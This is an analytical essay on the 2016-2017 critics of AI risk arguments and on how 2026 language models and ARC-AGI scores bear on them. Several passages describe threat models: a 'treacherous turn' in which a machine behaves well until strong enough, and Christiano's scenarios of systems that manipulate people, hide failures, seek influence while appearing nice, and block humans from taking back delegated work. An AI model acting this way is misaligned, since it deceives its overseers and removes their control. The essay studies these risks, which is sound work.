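Across the 12 cases, AI is about 118 years away on average and the work takes about 33 years. Waiting 84 years to start, roughly the difference between those averages, would be too late in 8 cases. Starting today is too late in 3 cases and starting in 30 years is too late in 5, so a 30-year delay adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of finishing late, even though half the cases put AI a century or more away.

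If everyone could be sure that AI was 300 years off, only the bottom row would matter and nobody would need to start for 240 years. So Ng's first claim justifies waiting only if he could be nearly certain of it. In the Fusion interview, he guessed hundreds or thousands of years and said "I don't know".

His second claim is a better reason to wait. In the table, a year of work counts the same whether it is done today or later. If researchers can do useful work only in the last 20 years before AI arrives, once they can see what the machines will look like, then starting earlier would gain nothing, and work that needs 30 or 60 years would be late whatever anyone did. Early work helps only if some of it applies to the machines that people eventually build.

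Yudkowsky pointed to three already published lists of research problems, including one from 2016 by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark said that 37 teams had presented safety research "full of equations and matrices" at a two-day workshop before a January 2017 conference. These examples show that researchers had found things to do, but not that the results would apply to a superintelligence, as some people sympathetic to the research admitted. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion of the Fusion interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter thought Ng's "I don't know how to productively work on that" was accurate even for someone who had looked into the issue, but complained that Ng hadn't asked whether it was worth working on unproductively for a while.

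That is a sensible question, because a new field usually has to start that way. But it is hard to say how much unproductive work is worth funding, and the lead-time argument doesn't include an estimate.

### Waiting for the alarm

People who accept this arithmetic might still plan to wait until AI is visibly close. Yudkowsky argued against that plan in his fire-alarm essay, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced on 16 October.

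The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone did something about it 75 percent of the time. When two actors sat in the room and pretended not to care, the figure was 10 percent. In five out of eight groups of three students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

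Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works because it solves this social problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. There might be many signs that AGI was close, but people would always be able to argue about whether they meant that.

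One reason he gave was that even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project, he argued, know even less.

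Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field of neural networks could do about five years earlier.

This point about tools can also be used to defend waiting, which Yudkowsky didn't discuss. If better tools double the pace of safety research every five years, work that would take 30 years at today's pace takes about 12 if it starts now. If it starts in ten years, it ends about 15 years from now, only about three years later. This is a better argument for delay than anything in Ng's interviews, but it works only for research that better tools speed up, not for a problem that needs decades of thought.

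Yudkowsky thought that confident predictions of a distant AGI were not based on any real model. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other said a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, scores on the schemas improved greatly but stayed below 80 percent, so that prediction had not been proved wrong when he wrote.

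His other evidence was a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines taking over every occupation within 121 years, but the same chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. If the safety work needs 50 years, we have 71 years to spare by the first forecast and are already six years late by the second. A commenter pointed out that the researchers who gave the longer figure had first answered questions about a series of particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. That would explain some of the gap, but it doesn't make either number more reliable.

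Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples, and both worked on technologies that were eventually built. In the MetaFilter forum thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which discussed the essay, a reader objected that AI had the opposite history, having been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, writing that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago. His point was that the words sound the same whether or not they are true. It follows that nobody can be confident that AGI is near, either.

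A commenter on the essay compared forecasting AI to waiting for a 20-sided die to show a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a forecaster who says "about 20 more" at that moment has made no mistake. Yet the chance of a 1 within the next ten rolls is always about 40 percent. The analogy is imperfect because AI research makes progress, while each roll is independent of the last. Fermi himself knew three months in advance that his reactor would work. But a person outside the leading laboratory may be in much the same position as someone watching the die.

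Yudkowsky wrote, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period," but he could not have known that. Another commenter noted that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced since childhood. Governments or companies could likewise agree beforehand on a sign and how to respond to it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, later proposed a set of warning signs that he called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether there would be enough time between these signs and the arrival of AGI. A sign is useful only if it comes at least L years ahead, so whether any alarm would be early enough depends on the same unknown lead time.

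So far, events have more or less matched Yudkowsky's prediction. According to the online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and AI has since managed all of them without convincing most people that it is. They may have been right to remain unconvinced, at least by chess.

### Brooks and the seven sins

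The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought people were far too quick to worry about AI. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), which he posted on his site on 7 September, listed seven common mistakes that make AI seem more powerful and closer than it is. A month later, MIT Technology Review published a version titled *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, in which he wrote that such mistakes lead to "fears of things that are not going to happen", including the singularity and an AI that has different values from ours and tries to destroy us.

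Some of the mistakes Brooks criticized were about speed. He mocked a forecast that robots would leave only 50,000 people in one line of work within 10 to 20 years, when no robots were doing that work and there had been no realistic demonstrations. In a passage reprinted in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he wrote that new robots and AI systems almost always take "far, far, longer" to be widely used than people inside or outside the field expect. He also distrusted extrapolation from exponential growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes him as saying that an exponential can "collapse suddenly when a physical limit is hit", or when continuing it is no longer profitable.

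Another mistake Brooks described is confusing performance with competence. When a person does one task well, we can guess what else they can do. Someone who recognizes a frisbee in a photograph probably knows that people throw it and that it isn't food. Brooks pointed out that we make the same guess about a program, but the program may recognize frisbees without having any other information about them.

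Yudkowsky agreed with him about some cases. He thought Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. He thought AlphaGo was different because DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go. So he accepted the distinction between performance and competence, but thought competence was starting to improve as well.

Brooks's point about deployment is strong against forecasts of mass unemployment, since robots can't take a million jobs until someone has built and installed a great many of them. It is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which the danger could come from one very capable system soon after its makers finish it. Slow deployment would give people more time only if the danger grows with the number of machines in use.

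Showing that people overestimate how fast AI will advance doesn't show that the feared event is "not going to happen". One of Brooks's own seven sins is a reason for caution, because it starts from Amara's Law, named after the futurist Roy Amara. Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the law that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If that holds for AI, superintelligence would take longer to arrive than most people expect, but its eventual effects would be larger.

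Brooks argued that we can't know the limits of a technology that is far enough from anything we understand, which supports Ng's second claim. Inverse illustrated this by imagining Johannes Gutenberg being shown a Kindle and having no idea that it needs charging. Gutenberg could not have written useful rules for battery safety either. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the dangerous machines resemble the ones researchers can already study, which nobody could tell in 2017.

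Brooks gave examples of technology arriving later than predicted, and Yudkowsky gave examples of it arriving sooner. Neither counted how often each kind of error happens, so their examples are better evidence that AI forecasts are unreliable than that they err in one direction. Because alignment work may need a long lead time, that unreliability is a reason for some people to start early, provided the work takes few resources and has some chance of being useful. Yudkowsky said that anyone who meant to work on alignment "later" should at least spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could and publishing it, even if it wasn't good enough.

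## Which version of AI risk were the critics attacking?

The critics were not all attacking the same claim. At least four claims went under names like "the singularity" and "AI risk" in 2016 and 2017, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others. Walsh expected superhuman machines within decades, Ng thought anything dangerous was centuries away, and Cegłowski's example was a robot that remakes itself over a weekend.

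### Kurzweil, the seed AI and Bostrom

According to Walsh, Kurzweil extended current trends to predict that the singularity would happen around 2045. Kurzweil welcomed the prospect, and the case for fearing AI doesn't depend on his date or his trend lines. In his reply to Chollet on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky wrote that he "obviously" didn't consider himself a Kurzweilian.

In the seed AI version, one program in one laboratory improves itself from roughly the human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, before anyone else can catch up. Proponents and critics often call this "foom". Chollet criticized this version, and Yudkowsky agreed that Chollet's description was more or less what he had meant by "seed AI" in 1998.

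*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for discontinuous progress. He argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out quickly or explode, because anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". This is too strong, because an AI with returns to research of 0.8 and a first doubling that takes a year would neither fizzle out nor explode. It would become about a thousand times as capable in 25 years.

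Bostrom's argument is broader. It allows for superintelligence to come from software, copied brains or other routes, and for a takeoff to last anywhere from minutes to centuries. But Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that Bostrom's case for catastrophe relies on a sudden jump in capability. A jump could put one system so far ahead of all others that it could take over the world. It would also leave people no chance to solve alignment by trial and error, and it would make possible a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to have to. A reader who summarized the post pointed out that if progress were gradual, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and fail.

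The fourth claim is that AI systems with the wrong goals are dangerous even if they improve gradually and none ever becomes far more capable than the rest.

### Danger without an explosion

Russell had argued since 2014 that the danger comes from competence. A machine that is very good at reaching its objective may sacrifice anything the objective leaves out. A machine told only to minimize a factory's running costs, for example, has no reason to keep the river clean. The argument applies to any capable machine with an incomplete objective, whether or not the machine improved itself and however long it took to become capable.

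In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues applied similar reasoning to ordinary machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess. MIRI described their approach as working on problems that are easier to address in present and near-future systems but probably still matter in much larger ones. Neither of the robot's failures would be catastrophic, so a case for catastrophic risk also needs an argument about what happens when such systems run a large part of the world.

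Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, later argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. By a slow takeoff he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, and thought the earlier kind would already transform the economy.

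This is slow only by comparison with foom. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, when 3 percent is normal. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height has no sudden jumps.

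In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways a gradual takeoff could end badly. The first arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because someone can check which methods work, but it can't learn that way to help Bob decide whether he should. As machines get better at whatever people can measure, companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding failures. Many people get richer for a while. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

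Christiano's second route ends more suddenly. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and a system that seeks influence for its own purposes will score well because it gains influence by doing good work. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they reward the appearance of niceness. Christiano imagined such systems behaving well until the world depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. He didn't know how often training would produce them, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. A faster takeoff would make both problems worse, but he wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years".

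He gave a simpler picture in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from taking the work back.

The reader who summarized Adamczewski's post objected that gradual progress should give people time to notice and correct bad goals in early systems, but wasn't satisfied with this objection. Early misalignment might be obvious and still be hard to fix, and companies might keep using a system that was aligned enough to be useful. The reader expected people to cope anyway, "mostly because of meta-level faith in humanity". Adamczewski noted that, as of 2019, supporters of the argument for risk under gradual progress had worked it out in much less detail than Bostrom had his, and that they seemed undecided about whether the harm would count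 as an existential risk.

### What each argument would defeat

The table shows how much each critic's main arguments, if sound, would weaken each claim. "Partly" means that an argument would rule out some forms of the claim or make it less likely.

| Argument | Kurzweil's singularity around 2045 | A seed AI takes over within weeks | Bostrom's argument | Danger from gradual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
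| Walsh: each improvement is smaller than the last | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Walsh: intelligence may have a limit not far above ours | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cegłowski: a mind can't keep tweaking itself, and it needs a long childhood | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cegłowski and Chollet: great intelligence doesn't bring great power | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cegłowski: a complex mind won't pursue a simple goal, and may be idle | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
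| Kelly: intelligence has no single scale | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Kelly: discoveries need slow experiments | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Chollet: the rest of the world holds progress to a straight line | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Ng: dangerous AI is too far off to work on | Yes | Only its urgency | Only its urgency | Only its urgency |

Cegłowski's comparison of the belief to a religion isn't in the table, because it gives a reason to trust believers less but wouldn't refute any of the four claims.

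Most of these arguments are about speed, so they barely weaken the claim in the last column. Walsh's six arguments are the clearest example. All of them could be right, and by his own forecast people would still have superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years and would then face Russell's question of what objectives to give them. Walsh described Bostrom as predicting a technological singularity and arguing that it threatened humanity. But Walsh used "singularity" to mean exponential growth, and a machine far more capable than people can threaten them whether or not its capabilities grew exponentially.

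The arguments about power and motives also apply to slow progress in AI. If intelligence brought no power, it wouldn't matter whether a machine gained it over a weekend or over thirty years. But in the cat example, Hawking has to get his cat into the carrier against its will, whereas Christiano's machines don't have to overpower anyone at first, because people hand them the work. They don't all need ambitions either. A system that only raises a company's measured profits could contribute to Christiano's first scenario.

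Cegłowski worried about exploitation and social control, so a world of automated manipulation in pursuit of profit is closer to what he feared than to what he was mocking. He blamed the people running the systems, while Christiano thought those people would eventually lose control too.

### What the proponents said they believed

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski ends with five "cruxes", beliefs whose loss would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's arguments:

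1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. More computational ability can help a machine improve itself, and this can create a loop whose doubling time is "closer to weeks than to years".
4. Companies have a strong financial motive to build autonomous agents that roughly maximize whatever objective their makers assign.
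5. A general problem solver would be easier to build without human-like empathy than with it.

Only the third belief is about speed, but speed strongly affects whether one project can get far ahead of all the others. If capability doubles every month, a project that is six months ahead of its rivals is 64 times as capable. If it doubles every two years, the same lead makes the project only about 19 percent more capable. Walsh, Kelly and Chollet all argued against a loop that doubles capability within weeks, so they were attacking something that MIRI said it believed and considered important.

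Yudkowsky defined his position more broadly that December in his reply to Chollet on MIRI's site. He called recursive self-improvement "only one input" into what he now called "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. Even if Chollet was right about self-improvement, then, a machine could still get far ahead through better training or more hardware. Yudkowsky also said he knew of no major technical writer on his side, including himself and Bostrom, who thought a mind could solve problems independently of its environment, as Chollet's phrase "brain in jar" suggested. He still argued that capability could grow quickly, and his favorite example was AlphaGo Zero's three days of training.

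MIRI had accused an earlier critic, Davis, of exaggerating Bostrom's claims. In its reply, MIRI said Davis had attributed to Bostrom the views that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity", that making a machine intelligent is more or less easy, and that a superintelligence could easily outsmart eight billion people and achieve "virtual omnipotence". MIRI answered that Bostrom had claimed none of this, and that an AI could have a decisive advantage over humanity without being all-powerful, just as humans have one over chimpanzees.

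MIRI was right about infinity. One of Bostrom's equations reaches an infinite value after 18 months, but he wrote that its assumptions would fail as the system approached physical limits, and that his equations were only illustrations. He also wrote that one could replace the single scale of intelligence with a profile of many abilities, which weakens Kelly's first heresy. Davis had a stronger case about omnipotence. "Virtual omnipotence" doesn't seem like much of an exaggeration given a passage that Cegłowski quotes in his talk on Idle Words, in which Bostrom imagines tiny factories releasing nerve gas or mosquito-like missiles "from every square meter of the globe" at the same moment.

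The reply to Davis also breaks Bostrom's position down into five questions: whether the first superintelligence will come from self-improving systems, how much of the improvement will come from abilities that reinforce themselves, whether improvement will accelerate or keep stalling, whether the machine's other abilities will keep up, and whether the whole process will take decades, months or hours. MIRI summarized Bostrom's answer as saying that a fast or moderate explosion is likely. So even in a defender's careful restatement, Bostrom expected the rapid takeoff that the critics attacked. Walsh had also found this expectation in a 2002 article, where Bostrom wrote that the period in which humans and machines were roughly matched "will likely be brief".

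### Hanson's case that foom was the reason to hurry

Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on the subject years before, thought that the case for early work on AI risk depended on foom. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017), an August post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he complained that almost nobody had recently examined how likely foom was, and that Bostrom's book "basically just assumes the scenario".

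Hanson compared AI systems with organizations. Firms, cities and nations are smarter and more powerful than most individuals, yet people largely control them without inspecting their inner workings. A company's owners try not to lose control of it, because they would lose their investment and might have to pay for the damage. If it harms others anyway, people can sue it, stop dealing with it or support politicians who will restrain it. Hanson saw no clear reason why such controls should stop working if AI spread gradually through the economy. He thought outsiders could mostly wait and deal with problems as they came up, since they understood so little about future systems.

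Foom would remove these protections. In Hanson's description, a small team makes a big improvement to its AI's design, and the improved system helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself. No court or competitor could then restrain it, so safety would depend mostly on its initial design.

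Hanson stressed how much a person has to believe to expect this. They must think that one small team will outrun everyone else, including other teams with similar machines. Believing that machines will be much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that a world full of such machines will grow much faster than ours is not enough. He saw only one other good reason for society to worry, a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, which he thought very hard and not obviously worth attempting.

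The comparison with organizations fails if machines replace the people in them. A rogue company needs employees, who can resign or testify, and human judges and police officers can stop it. In *What failure looks like*, machines also do much of the work of the police, the bureaucracy and the army, and a military leader may one day give an order and find that nothing happens. Hanson's method relies on institutions staying under human control while everything around them changes.

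*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply drafted in August 2017 but published only after a later post by Hanson, lists four reasons to hurry even without foom. People's property rights might not survive once machines were far more capable than their owners. Aligning a system would probably add to its cost, so if the first human-level systems were not aligned, safer ones would struggle to catch up. Machines might take over the economy slowly on their own timescale but quickly on ours. And superintelligent machines might be good enough at propaganda to change what people want.

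Hanson answered in the comments that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources put into it. With enough warning, people could save resources now and spend far more later, when they knew what the systems looked like. Another commenter doubted that research works this way, arguing that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have invented general relativity fifty times as fast. Hanson did want a few people to keep watch in the meantime. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it was the wrong time for a large effort.

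His argument is more about urgency than danger. It gives a good reason to delay if a slow takeoff leaves decades to respond, but a much weaker one if the takeoff leaves only three or four years, as in Davidson's model. Many legislatures need longer than that to settle a new question.

### Did the proponents move their ground?

By 2019, some supporters of AI safety work thought the case for it had changed. The philosopher Will MacAskill, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, said that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, wanted the field to keep growing but thought people had examined the classic arguments too little, given the millions of dollars and many careers they had redirected (Future of Humanity Institute, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). Hanson also thought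 the arguments had received too little scrutiny.

The LessWrong post argues that proponents had only become less confident about a sudden jump. Both camps still expected a machine better than people at everything to improve very quickly. Christiano said everyone agreed that by the time such a machine existed, "progress has probably exploded". The camps disagreed about what would happen before then.

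So the old and new views are compatible, but they don't justify the same fears. If many systems are nearly equal when one of them passes the human level, that system will have a much harder time taking over the world alone. People will also have had years of experience with weaker systems. These two differences undercut much of the case for catastrophe that Adamczewski found in Bostrom's book.

The dates are evidence against the charge that proponents invented the gradual version to escape the critics. Russell's argument came before all the essays of 2016 and 2017, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared four months before Cegłowski's talk. The different views also had largely different proponents. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as taking over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, who had used gradualism to argue against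 hurrying. Yudkowsky broadened his account of how a machine might get ahead but still expected it to happen fast.

Proponents of AI risk had therefore held both views before the critics wrote, but the best-known book argued for the faster one, and the detailed case for the slower one came later. If Walsh or Chollet persuaded a reader in 2017 who feared both a sudden disaster and a gradual one to stop fearing the sudden one, that reader should have become less worried about AI overall, but would still have needed a separate reason to stop fearing the gradual one.

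## Did later AI systems turn out as the critics expected?

The critics had expected AI to stay specialized, and Cegłowski had doubted that a machine would be good at persuading people or would want much. AlphaGo Zero, one of the most impressive AI programs of 2017, could only play Go. By late 2026, companies were selling large language models that could write software, draft legal documents and prove theorems.

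### One model for many jobs

Kelly imagined hundreds of specialized artificial minds and no general-purpose one. Language models have instead become more general. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, in which the same model did legal assignments that required finding facts across several documents, completed multi-step professional tasks, and answered questions from spreadsheets, such as how much California's Medicaid program had spent on medical transport. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and with beating the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

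Language models probably have broader abilities than AlphaGo Zero partly because people have written about nearly everything. A network that learns to predict text learns about law, chemistry and programming from the same training, whereas AlphaGo Zero was trained only on Go.

Kelly also argued that specialists would outperform a general-purpose mind, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI configured a version of the new model for lawyers, and it scored higher on legal assignments than the general version. But the legal version is the general model with adjustments rather than a separate kind of mind.

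He was closer to right in expecting AIs to be far ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. In late November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A claim this large needs confirmation from other mathematicians. The same issue called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

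### Do the scores rise together?

GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities did not all improve together. By OpenAI's figures, it beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam and by 6.2 on another, GDPval v2. Its score on an independent coding index stayed at 53, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which drew on a report by the technology site Wccftech. Users complained that it went round in circles on long tasks and gave answers that were hard to interpret. thezvi's *AI #197* concluded that "its brain gets smart, but its head gets dumb".

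It is also hard to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra is smarter than its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam and passed legal assignments more than twice as often. But Fable led 65 to 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. The ranking therefore depends on which tests someone picks and how they weight them, as it did for the imaginary machine that was ahead of people on nine scales and behind on the tenth.

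Across models released over several years, however, scores on different tests are bound to be correlated, because a leading model of 2026 beats one from 2020 at almost anything either can attempt. That correlation isn't enough to show that a single underlying ability produces the scores. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both grow with age. Similarly, test scores in law and mathematics could both rise each year because companies train for both. A fairer check is to compare models released at about the same time, like Astra and Fable, and among these a model that is stronger in one ability is not reliably stronger in others.

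For someone worried about AI, however, the trend over years matters more than which of two rivals is ahead. A machine can progress unevenly and still surpass people at most of the things that give people power.

### Strange intelligence

Writing with language models in mind, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a view close to Kelly's in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by how well a system can achieve goals in different environments, but they think any way of weighting the goals and environments is arbitrary. They argue that if a machine scores 3.56 under one model of intelligence, it will score very differently under another model that is about as plausible.

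Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with failures few people would have, sometimes within one subject. Their main example comes from image recognition. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet a program that labeled the original correctly will mislabel the altered version. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, whereas critics of neural networks took such mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

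The philosophers' view rules out a favorite argument on each side. Skeptics can't conclude that an AI system lacks broad intelligence because it fails bizarrely at one task, and enthusiasts can't conclude that it has broad intelligence because it excels on one kind of test, such as an IQ test. Both restrictions are sensible, and the philosophers would expect the mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Their forecast is less well supported. They think a machine that beats people at nearly every intellectual task is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman strengths and lasting weaknesses, because machines and brains are built so differently. That difference is a reason to expect some weaknesses to remain, but not to expect them to be important. For example, they list detecting electric fields in water among the things humans can't do, yet people can still catch electric fish.

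### The record of Chollet's own test

Chollet went on to design a test of the kind of intelligence he thought AI lacked, the ability to learn something new. He published the first version in 2019, and the series is now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover what their moves do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all of the games.

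| Test | Date | Score | Who or what achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Best general AI model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | End of 2025 | 24% | Best entry in the year's public competition |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own figure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Best general AI model |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness |
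| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, harness not reported |

The competition figure comes from ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that runs the tests. That year 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and nobody won the grand prize. TecStudio reported the November result second-hand and said that ARC Prize had confirmed it.

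Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

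OpenAI had run into this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly that the company was puzzled. It turned on two settings, one to retain reasoning and one to condense long conversations, and the score tripled. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the scores came from different tests, and acknowledged that its own launch coverage had compared them without disclosing the difference. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still an eightfold improvement.

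The Standard figure is better for comparing models because every company's model is tested the same way. But the 99.9 percent figure is more informative about what a machine can do. People playing a new game remember what they were thinking three moves ago, and nobody would measure human ability by limiting people's memory to written notes.

The gap between the two figures also gives some support to Chollet's 2017 essay, in which he argued that a brain is only one part of a working intelligence. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one, so the harness affected its score more than reasoning effort did. However, the missing part was better memory, which engineers could add without retraining the model. Chollet had in mind bodies, childhoods and whole civilizations, which would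 take much longer to provide.

### What the games measure

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play.

In the Standard harness, letting Astra think more also made the test cheaper. At medium effort, the run cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 percent. At maximum effort, it cost $26,098 and scored 62.7 percent, because the model solved games in fewer moves. This is a little evidence against Kelly's "thinkism" argument that intelligence can't stand in for experiments. Each move in these games is an experiment, and the model needed fewer of them when it thought better. The result doesn't show how useful better thinking would be in biology, where a single experiment may take years.

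Chollet also claimed in 2017 that every intelligent system is specialized. That claim is hard to reconcile with a machine that learns dozens of unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, unless "specialized" just means unable to solve every conceivable problem. But the count of actions leaves out what Astra learned in training, which was far more than any human player has read. The count therefore shows that the finished system learns quickly, but not that its makers can produce such a system from as little experience as a child has.

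A high score also doesn't amount to general intelligence by itself. ARC Prize made this point about its own test, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Its puzzles are closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect, unlike much of life. Even a narrow program can earn some points. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one they built without a neural network, which searches for short programs that would explain the example grids. It scored 13.33 percent on the public part of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The case for the generality of language models is that the same systems do well on Chollet's puzzles and on law, mathematics and programming.

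### The recipe of 2016

Cegłowski and Walsh were right that AI was advancing mainly because engineers trained bigger but fairly simple networks on more data. That is still largely how companies build language models. The first and largest stage of training teaches a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Engineers measure success at this by perplexity. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N, its perplexity is

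(p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N).

According to thezvi, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time in late 2026 and proposed it as a way for companies to track and pace their progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. OpenAI would probably not have proposed this measure unless predicting text were still a good guide to what its models can do.

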